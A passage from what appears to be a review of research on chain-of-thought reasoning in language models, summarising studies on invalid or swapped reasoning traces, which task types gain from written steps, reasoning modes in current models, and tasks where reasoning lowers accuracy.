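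The researchers had GPT-2 write about each puzzle in six ways. In the free version, they prompted it with the puzzle and the question, followed by "Explain!", and used the first four sentences of its continuation as the added text. Three few-shot versions put two solved puzzles first. The solutions spelled out the conclusions in one version, the rules in another and both in the third. The last two versions had GPT-2 complete a sentence that began "Therefore, Jill". In the structured version, it did this four times independently. In the recursive version, the prompt for each new sentence included the sentences it had already written.

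The table describes what GPT-2 wrote about Jill. The last column shows which answer had the most mentions in the rules and GPT-2's text combined. Before GPT-2 wrote anything, "guilty" and "innocent" had one mention each.

| Version | What GPT-2 wrote | Most mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Free | A question about how innocence differs from guilt, and a remark that the guilty are not innocent | guilty |
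| Few-shot, conclusions | That Jill is green and therefore innocent | innocent |
| Few-shot, rules | The two relevant rules in order, then the right conclusion | guilty |
| Few-shot, both | A correct first step, then an invented rule that loud people are innocent | innocent |
| Structured | "Jill is guilty", repeated | guilty |
| Recursive | "Jill is guilty", repeated | guilty |

For comparison, the researchers also added text that GPT-2 had not written. Two baselines did not use the solution. One repeated a randomly chosen answer four times, and the other copied four random statements from the puzzle. Two "oracles" were based on the solution. One listed the intermediate conclusions, and the other repeated the correct answer four times, which raised accuracy above 80%.

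GPT-2's own text raised accuracy by up to 9 points on puzzles where counting misled it, and by up to 6 points on some puzzles with only two misleading distractors, where GPT-2 already did fairly well. Accuracy fell where counting happened to work, as in puzzles with no misleading distractors and no contraposition. These gains come from the best version for each kind of puzzle, so someone who picked one version in advance would gain less. Recursive text was usually best on puzzles without contraposition, where it even did better than the oracle that listed the intermediate conclusions, though few-shot text did best on the hardest of these puzzles.

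Noise could produce part of this pattern. Suppose counting gives the right answer to 20% of one group of puzzles and 90% of another. Added text that made GPT-2 choose at random would bring both groups to 33%, a gain of 13 points for the first and a loss of 57 for the second, without any reasoning. But noise can't explain the 6-point gain on puzzles where GPT-2 was already doing better than chance, so the added text must have favoured the right answer there.

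### The same rule, with better luck

The added text could have helped either by getting GPT-2 to stop counting and use a better rule, or by giving it more mentions of the right answer to count. To find out which, Betz and colleagues defined a puzzle's "total epistemic luck" as the number of times the right answer's key word appears in the puzzle and the added text together, excluding mentions that follow "not".

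Without added text, the probability GPT-2 assigned to the right answer, compared only with its negation, rose steadily with luck, from 0.25 with no mentions to more than 0.8 with six. With added text, the probability rose with luck in much the same way, and the text added between 0.35 and 0.7 mentions on average. GPT-2 therefore seems to have kept the same rule, which now succeeded more often. The researchers write that "the final prediction remains 'stupid'", and any reasoning happened while GPT-2 was writing the added text.

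This measure has a weakness: it counts only mentions of the right answer, so text that mentions every option equally also raises it.

The researchers also measured how close each text was to the problem description, using a second language model to turn both into lists of numbers that could be compared. On puzzles without contraposition, accuracy was 24 points higher with the closest 7% of recursive texts than with no added text, and 16 points higher with the closest structured texts. On puzzles with contraposition, the automatic measure showed no relationship between closeness and accuracy, but the researchers found one when they reread the texts.

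Some of the 24 points may reflect easier puzzles rather than closeness itself, because GPT-2 may also have stayed closer to the description on those puzzles. In a regression, the number of rules needed and the number of misleading distractors explained 2.7% of the variation in whether GPT-2 was right. Adding three measures of closeness (to the description, the question and the correct answer) raised this only to 9.8%.

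Repetition was a good sign in structured text but a bad one in recursive text. GPT-2 wrote the four structured sentences independently, so agreement among them worked rather like a majority vote. About half of the recursive texts were one sentence repeated four times, probably because GPT-2 had failed to draw any further conclusion from what it had written.

### Worked examples with invalid steps

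GPT-2 rarely wrote a sound argument, so these experiments couldn't show how much soundness matters to a model that can write one. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested stronger models by making the reasoning in the prompts' worked solutions invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39 as well.

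In other versions, the researchers scrambled the order of a valid solution or replaced it with a solution to a different problem, such as how long Patricia's hair needs to be. The table gives percent accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained on step-by-step solutions to this kind of problem.

| Worked solutions in the prompt | InstructGPT | Newer InstructGPT | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
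|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| About something else | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Examples with invalid reasoning gave the older InstructGPT about 73% of the gain that valid ones did. Flan-PaLM did equally well with either kind. The examples evidently don't teach these models much arithmetic. They mostly show the model that it should write out steps, and what the steps should be about.

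Despite the invalid examples, InstructGPT mostly wrote valid steps of its own, and when its answer was right, the steps almost always led to it properly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that InstructGPT could do without valid reasoning of its own. With the examples about something else, however, 15 of the 20 outputs that the researchers read were irrelevant to the question, and accuracy was lower than when InstructGPT wrote no steps at all.

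Critics objected that the tests were few and easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues responded by testing on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because language models did badly on them. One of their invalid examples turned "not not True" into "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. On average, Codex did nearly as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers. The researchers also found errors in at least three of the published prompts they had started from, including a claim that −61 × −3 is 123. They could afford to test only one model, but *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

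### Models trained on the wrong search

Researchers can get a model to write invalid text by training it on invalid text. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues did this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each maze with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores cell by cell, always continuing from the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. They used a log of this search, which can run to thousands of tokens, as the trace and the path to the goal as the answer.

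The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the paths alone, another from the correct traces and paths, and a third from swapped traces, where each maze came with its own correct path but the search log of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a legal path. The second and third columns are for types of maze that the models had not seen in training.

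| Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

None of the third model's traces was valid for the maze it was solving. When the researchers instead trained models on mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces had a larger lead, 89.1% to 56.2%, and it led again when they repeated the experiment with different starting weights. Mixing the two kinds of trace worked worse than using either kind alone. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

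Reinforcement learning then improved the paths without reliably improving the traces. For mazes with random walls, the correct-trace model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came after a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

A log from another maze contains no information about how to solve this one, so the gain must come from something else. The log may work as filler that the model has learned to use. It may also help during training, because any log gives the model much more practice with coordinates and neighbouring cells than a bare path does. Comparing the three versions doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

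The benefit also seems to depend on training from scratch. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an already pretrained model, it solved at least 98% of the familiar mazes with any of the three kinds of data. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on paths only, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. On cave-like mazes, the figures were 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1%, in the same order. Valmeekam and colleagues treat these results as support for their main finding because the model did better after training on swapped traces than without fine-tuning, but on both of these types of maze it improved more after training on paths alone.

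*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper by several of the same researchers, goes further. It argues that calling such text "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces" confuses people about what the models are and how to use them. The maze results support part of this argument, since they show that text can look like a search, and help, without being a search of the maze in question. They don't show this for text from large pretrained models.

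### School problems with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on school mathematics, found almost the reverse of the maze result. The study used iGSM, which generates word problems and records which quantities each step needs. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in a manatee, and the model must find the number of organs per marsh. The researchers trained small transformers with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

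| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model that wrote traces for the wrong problem still got 81.7% of answers right, but the model without traces got 87.6%. Most of the correct answers were on short problems. On longer ones, both models did little better than always answering zero, which scores about 15% because the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 23.

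The scrambled traces are better evidence that invalid text can help. The researchers shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences, so that no trace could pass a check. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still solved 43.5% of the 20-operation problems, compared with 18.0% for the model without traces. However, the scrambled part still contained the original names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact.

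Even the model trained only on correct traces didn't always write valid ones. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the error. Some errors may be harmless. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one fails the check but gets the right number. Still, on problems harder than those in training, a correct answer was clearly weaker evidence of a valid derivation, even though traces helped most on such problems.

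### Flawed solutions for pretrained models

Pretrained models can learn a lot from solutions that contain mistakes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 long solutions written by a reasoning model. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers raised the average to 63.1%, and training on correct solutions with 70% of the digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0%. Shuffling all the steps in the solutions removed the gain, leaving the average at 56.1%.

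Content matters too, because replacing every digit reduced the average to 2.7%. The paper's subtitle, "structure, not content, is what matters", is therefore too strong. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Qwen to check its work and change approach, using mathematics it had already learned. This worked even when many of the digits were wrong, but not when all of them were.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that small models sometimes learned more from a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. One reason the paper gives is that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. Another is that model-written text is closer to what the small model would write itself. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results, which supports this second explanation.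 But correctness still made a large difference on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 36% after training on solutions with correct answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones.

For questions about a given text, the results vary with the test and the model. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) paired correct answers with short traces that named either the right question type and relevant facts, or the wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned models in percent. CoTemp QA contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple made-up stories.

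| Test and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones by 11 points in the first row, but correct traces did better with the larger Llama model on the same test. In three of the four rows, correct traces did worse than no trace, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much correctness matters when a trace is useful.

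When a problem does need its steps, a mistake in one of them usually matters. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 601 traces that ended in a wrong answer, early errors typically carried through to the end. Because the sample includes only failed traces, it can't show how often a model recovers from an early error.

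## Which kinds of question gain?

Questions that need calculation or formal logic gain far more from a chain of thought than most other questions. Researchers established this in 2024 for models prompted to write out steps, and it still broadly holds for reasoning models. Newer studies have found some exceptions, including the recall of obscure facts.

### A survey of 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. If a paper had tried several prompts of one kind, the researchers used the best result. They excluded models fine-tuned on chains of thought and methods that use outside tools.

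A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking coin flips), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across all other categories, including commonsense, reading comprehension and translation, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

Several of the largest gains in the other categories came from tasks that involve some calculation or logic. One navigation task, for example, mostly requires counting steps. Each question in a set about moral scenarios requires two separate judgements, which the model has to combine into a single answer.

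Published comparisons may over-represent prompts that worked, but the researchers also ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Soft reasoning" covers tasks such as law-school admission questions and short murder mysteries.

| Type of question | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
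| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The averages combine very different results. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's score rose from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K but fell from 87.3% to 86.5% on CommonsenseQA. Llama 3.1 8B's score on CommonsenseQA fell by more than six points.

Writing out steps may also fail to help because the questions are too hard for the model. The mathematical group includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini scored between 21% and 26% on it with or without written steps, about what guessing would give. Results like these lower the average gain for the whole group.

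For the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense datasets, the researchers tested each of the 182 combinations of model and dataset for a statistically significant gain. Only 59 showed one, and 26 of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro.

### The equals sign

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and professional subjects, and MMLU Pro is a harder version. To see where the gains on these tests came from, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and the models' responses. The most useful feature was an equals sign, so they split the questions by whether "=" appeared in the question or the model's response. The table shows, for some of the models, the total gain from a chain of thought and how much of it came from questions with an equals sign, both in percentage points.

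| Model | MMLU, total gain | From "=" questions | MMLU Pro, total gain | From "=" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 2.3 | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 17.1 |

For GPT-4o, only 10.3% of the MMLU questions were in the "=" group. They added 2.4 points to the overall score, so accuracy on those questions rose by about 2.4 / 0.103 ≈ 23 points. The remaining questions added about 1.8 points, so accuracy on them rose by about 1.8 / 0.897 ≈ 2 points. The same calculation for MMLU Pro gives gains of 39 points with an equals sign and 1 point without.

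The paper reports that equals-sign questions account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. That figure fits Llama 3.1 70B, but the share ranges from 10% for Llama 2 7B to all of the gain for Qwen 2 7B, which did slightly worse on the other questions. The share is more consistent on MMLU Pro, where it was above 79% for every model except Mistral 7B.

Users can't use the equals sign to decide in advance whether to ask for steps, because it may appear only in the response. Its presence partly reflects how the model solved the question. It does explain some surprising results, such as large gains on business questions, many of which involved calculations about money.

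### Planning and calculating

Solving a word problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues separated these steps by having models write a formal plan first. For GSM8K, the plan was a short Python program. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that number is 20% too high. A program for this problem would divide 48 by 1.2, and running it gives 40.

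The researchers then got the answer from the plan in three ways. The model stated the result at once, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a solver (a conventional program) carried out the plan's calculation or logical deduction. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in percent. GSM8K-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K with larger numbers, and the ContextHub questions require simple logical deductions.

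| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 |

The plan alone added only about three points on each test, even though it contained all the information needed to find the answer. Most of the gain came from writing out the intermediate results. This fits the idea that a network can do only a limited number of dependent operations before it has to write something down. It also matches LaMDA's 2022 results on GSM8K, where writing only an equation before the answer did not help.

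The solver did much better than the model's own steps on large numbers and logic. The researchers call a chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such a solver. But on ordinary GSM8K, the solver had no advantage for Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini, which could already do the arithmetic reliably. A solver also needs a plan it can parse. It couldn't parse about 10% of Llama 3.1 70B's plans for ContextHub, and the researchers counted a random guess as the answer to those questions.

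For a commonsense question, the model usually has no such program to run. A model asked where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup may benefit from recalling a fact, but it has nothing to calculate.

### Why a fair test matches computation

A chain of thought takes much more computation than a direct answer, so comparing a single chain of thought with a single direct answer favours the chain of thought. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o wrote nearly 1,100 characters on average before its answer when prompted to reason, and about 10 when prompted to answer directly. It could have answered directly dozens of times with the same number of tokens. Sprague and colleagues therefore don't consider the 0.7-point gain outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks a success for chain of thought. They suggest that a fairer test would let the direct method combine answers from several prompts.

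Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with 60% of possible prompt wordings, and its errors with different wordings are independent. A majority vote over five wordings is then right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. A chain of thought that raised accuracy from 60% to 65% would be more accurate than a single direct answer but less accurate than either vote. The errors are rarely independent, so voting helps less than this. Voting lowers accuracy if most wordings lead to the wrong answer.

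Voting among many direct answers can use as much computation as writing out steps, but each answer starts again from the question, so none can build on another's partial result. Voting is therefore unlikely to match the gain from written steps on GSM8K, where they raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 18.5% to 85.4%. Comparing methods at equal computation matters most when the gain is small, because voting or filler text might then do just as well.

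### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Sprague and colleagues compared prompts, but studies of newer models often compare reasoning modes or different models. These comparisons don't measure the same thing.

| Comparison | What changes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instruction to write steps or answer at once | The model may write steps without being asked |
| Modes | Whether a hybrid model has reasoning on or off | Answers with reasoning off may still contain steps |
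| Models | A reasoning model replaces a different model | The models also differ in their training |

Asking a model to think step by step can make little difference to its accuracy when it already reasons before answering. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions for Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. On simple questions, the models wrote about 10% more reasoning tokens, and their average accuracy went from 96.7% to 96.4%. On hard problems, it went from 43.1% to 43.2%. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking reasoning models for a chain of thought slows them down and improves accuracy little or not at all.

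This comparison measures only the value of asking for written steps, because the models write them with either prompt. It doesn't show that the steps themselves have stopped helping. Asking can still help when reasoning is off. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. A chain-of-thought prompt considerably improved the answers of hybrid models with reasoning off.

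Turning reasoning off doesn't guarantee a direct answer, either. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted words that suggest reflection in the output of Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, with reasoning off, and found 113 on MATH-500 and 196 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without a reasoning mode, produced none on either test. An on/off comparison can therefore underestimate the value of written steps. It can also overestimate it if training a model to reason has made its direct answers worse, which Aggarwal and colleagues suspect happened to some Qwen3 models on questions with numerical answers.

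Comparisons between models are the hardest to interpret, because a difference in results could come from the written text, from the training that taught the models to write it, or from both. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) found that "Think" versions of models did better than "Instruct" versions on recall and on keeping track of changing states, often by large margins. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models did better than instruction-tuned ones on four of six tests but worse on LogiQA2, which rewards quick recognition of how an argument is built. When neither kind of model made a detectable error in its reasoning, both got 96 to 99% of the answers right. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from errors two to three times as often as the instruction-tuned ones.

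### Reasoning on and off in current models

Aggarwal and colleagues compared modes on very easy and very hard questions. The easy set has 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is, and 133 easy mathematics problems. The hard set has competition mathematics and 11 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, letter counting and logic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

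| Model | Easy, off | Easy, on | Hard, off | Hard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

The researchers found little evidence that reasoning significantly harms answers to easy questions. On the general questions, the average change for the four larger Qwen3 models was between −0.1 and +0.9 points, and the biggest loss for any type of answer was 1.1 points, on multiple-choice questions. The main drawback was the extra time, since Qwen3 models wrote roughly 1,400 to 1,600 reasoning tokens per easy question.

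The researchers chose questions in a way that widens the difference in gains between easy and hard ones. They kept an easy general question only if Llama 4 Maverick answered it correctly on all eight attempts, which left other models little room to improve. They kept a hard task only if Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on clearly beat the much larger Qwen3-235B with reasoning off. The gains on the hard set therefore show how much reasoning can help on tasks chosen because it helps, but give little evidence of how common such tasks are.

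DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a wider range of tests. The table gives scores in percent for its larger model, V4-Pro, with reasoning off and at two levels of effort.

| Test | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| MRCR (retrieval from very long inputs) | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
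| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE-Verified (software repair) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

Mathematics again gains the most, and programming also gains a lot. Even with reasoning off, the mathematics prompt still included an instruction to reason step by step. On reasoning and knowledge questions, the model also had room for only 8,000 tokens with reasoning off, compared with 128,000 at high effort and 384,000 at maximum effort. For mathematics, the table therefore compares a short written solution with a much longer one that used far more computation.

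Going by the 2024 categories, we would not have expected the large gain on MRCR, which mainly tests whether a model can find the right passage. A trace may help by letting the model write down possible passages and compare them before it answers.

A model repairing software can run commands and read the output, for up to 500 rounds, whether reasoning is on or off. It therefore gets some intermediate results in both modes, which may be why the gain on software repair is only seven points.

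Tasks that call for a quick judgement have shown smaller and less consistent effects:

- **Opinions and emotions.** *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports lower scores with reasoning on film reviews (91.5 to 86.7) and Amazon reviews (74.9 to 71.3), but slightly higher scores on fine-grained emotions (36.6 to 38.6). These averages combine on/off comparisons with comparisons between ordinary models and versions trained on a reasoning model's output, so they don't isolate the effect of the text.
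- **Survey answers.** *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three models predict how individual people would answer survey questions. Turning reasoning on changed accuracy by at most two points and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. When the models had the most information about each person, however, their predictions correlated more strongly with the real answers.
- **Letters and strings.** In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with reasoning on and 89.9% with it off when the prompt contained one worked example. Reasoning made little difference to Gemma 4 31B.

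The type of task is therefore only a rough guide to whether reasoning will help. Aggarwal and colleagues included letter counting among the hard tasks they selected because reasoning helped, yet reasoning lowered Qwen3.6's score on similar letter tasks. One likely reason is that Qwen3.6 was already right about 90% of the time without reasoning, so it had little room to improve.

### Why knowledge questions looked different in 2024

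Sprague and colleagues found little benefit on knowledge questions unless they involved calculation, but the 2026 recall experiments showed clear gains on questions about a single fact. These results are compatible because the studies differed in several ways.

The 2024 knowledge questions were all multiple choice, so models only had to recognize the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reverse questions were harder only when models had to produce the answer themselves. A list of options may provide some of the help that a chain of thought would otherwise provide. The 2024 datasets also included fairly easy school science questions, while SimpleQA-Verified consists of deliberately hard questions.

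Differences in training probably matter too. The recent studies mostly used models trained to reason, which may have learned to search their memory more effectively in writing. But such training isn't essential. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also tested Gemma 3 models, using only a chain-of-thought prompt to elicit reasoning. The share of facts that a model had stored but could not recall peaked at 40% without the prompt and 33% with it.

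The choice of metric makes some of the newer gains look larger. Sprague and colleagues scored one answer per question, while Gekhman and colleagues focused on whether any of up to 100 answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues' summary measure also divides each gain by the score with reasoning off, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as a gain of 100%, but a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. This makes gains look larger for weaker models and harder questions, where they found the largest effects.

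The metric can't account for all the difference, though. Reasoning also helped in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where one right answer in many attempts did not count as success. DeepSeek scored single answers, and V4-Pro still gained 12.9 points on SimpleQA-Verified at maximum effort. It gained only 1.2 points at high effort, so a test with a smaller reasoning budget could easily have missed the effect. The smaller V4-Flash started much lower, at 23.1%, and gained 5.8 points at high effort and 11.0 at maximum effort.

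In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when a chain of thought would help on questions without mathematics. For factual questions, later work suggests that reasoning helps more when the fact is harder to recall directly. Questions about rare facts gained more than those about popular ones, and reasoning raised GPT-5's recall of stored facts by 19 points on reverse questions, compared with 12 on direct ones. The number of steps in a question predicted the gain less well. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gekhman and colleagues could not rule out that the multistep questions in SimpleQA-Verified gained nothing.

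## On which tasks does accuracy fall?

Aggarwal and colleagues found that reasoning rarely does much harm on easy general questions. On some tasks, however, it lowers accuracy a lot. Sometimes a model reasons its way to a wrong answer when it would have been right without reasoning. In other cases it answers a question that it should have declined.

### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Researchers can't test chain of thought on every kind of task, so they need a way to guess where it will fail. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) based their guesses on findings from psychology that people do worse at certain tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In a 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of eight similar faces. Of those who first spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, 38%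 chose correctly, compared with 64% of those who spent the time on an unrelated task.

The researchers chose six tasks of this kind and adapted them for language models, with far more items than the original experiments had. They compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that asked for reasoning first. On three of the tasks, accuracy was much lower with the reasoning prompt.

One of these tasks was learning an artificial grammar, a set of rules for stringing letters together. A simple grammar might require a P, then any number of Ts, then a V or an X, and finally an S. It allows PVS and PTTXS but not PTVXS. The researchers gave the model 15 strings from a grammar, but not its rules, and asked whether a new string followed those rules. In half of the 4,400 problems, they had changed one letter of the new string so that it broke the rules.

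In the face task, the model saw an AI-generated face and had to find the same person among five other images. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of age, hair, eye colour and other features. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four models that did both tasks. Random guessing would give 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces.

| Model | Strings, direct | Strings, chain of thought | Faces, direct | Faces, chain of thought |
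|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a bigger loss for the strings, 36.3 points, but that figure compares two different models on 440 of the problems. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%, and GPT-4o answering directly got 94.0%. Most of the gap probably comes from reasoning, since GPT-4o's accuracy on a subset of the problems fell from 94.0% when it answered directly to 62.5% with a chain of thought.

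Liu and colleagues suggest that both tasks depend on patterns that are hard to put into words. This is plausible for the strings, because a network can learn which letters tend to follow which without being able to state the rules. When the researchers told GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a good strategy for these grammars, its accuracy with a chain of thought was still only 68.4%. When they had it write five lines of thought and vote for the best one, its accuracy was 64.6%. A chain of thought lowered accuracy for all but the simplest grammars, where accuracy was 100% with or without one.

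Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related loss in reasoning models, which often did worse than models without reasoning at inferring hidden rules from a few examples of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. People made up those rules, so it should be possible to state them. The researchers' explanation is that reasoning steps can amplify errors, which may also be part of why accuracy falls on the strings.

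The results on face recognition fit this explanation less well. If accuracy fell because words can't distinguish the faces, it should fall less when the faces match different descriptions. But on 100 such problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% when it reasoned in writing, a bigger loss than before. Its accuracy also fell, from 72% to 62%, when it only had to say whether two images showed the same person, so losing track of the order of the images isn't the cause either. In one attempt, GPT-4o compared hairstyle, ear shape and visible clothing, then picked the wrong image. Perhaps writing a comparison leads a model to focus on features that are easy to name, whether or not they help identify the person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model on the face recognition task, lost only three points.

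The third large loss was on a task that involves learning by trial and error. The model goes through a list of ten vehicles, guesses which of two classes each belongs to, and gets feedback after each guess. It repeats the list until it makes no mistakes or has done 15 rounds. One feature predicts the class of about eight vehicles in ten, and the rest are exceptions. In one list, most vehicles in one class suit a cold climate (one drives on glaciers, another was made in Norway), but that class also includes an exception, a vehicle with the licence plate D56KLM that drives in jungles. Every plate is different, and earlier guesses and feedback stay in the model's input, so after one round the model could get everything right by looking up each plate.

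GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o stopped improving once it got about eight out of ten vehicles right, which is the score the climate rule alone would give.

This task is easy to put into words. When a strongly worded prompt told the model to match licence plates, it did as well with a chain of thought as without. Without that prompt, its reasoning settled on the climate rule, and it followed that rule instead of using the correct answers already in the input. All three models date from 2024, and it is unclear whether current reasoning models, which often check their own work, would still overlook the plates.

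### Where the human parallel breaks down

Deliberation also hurts people on the other three tasks, but the researchers expected less harm to models there, and mostly found none.

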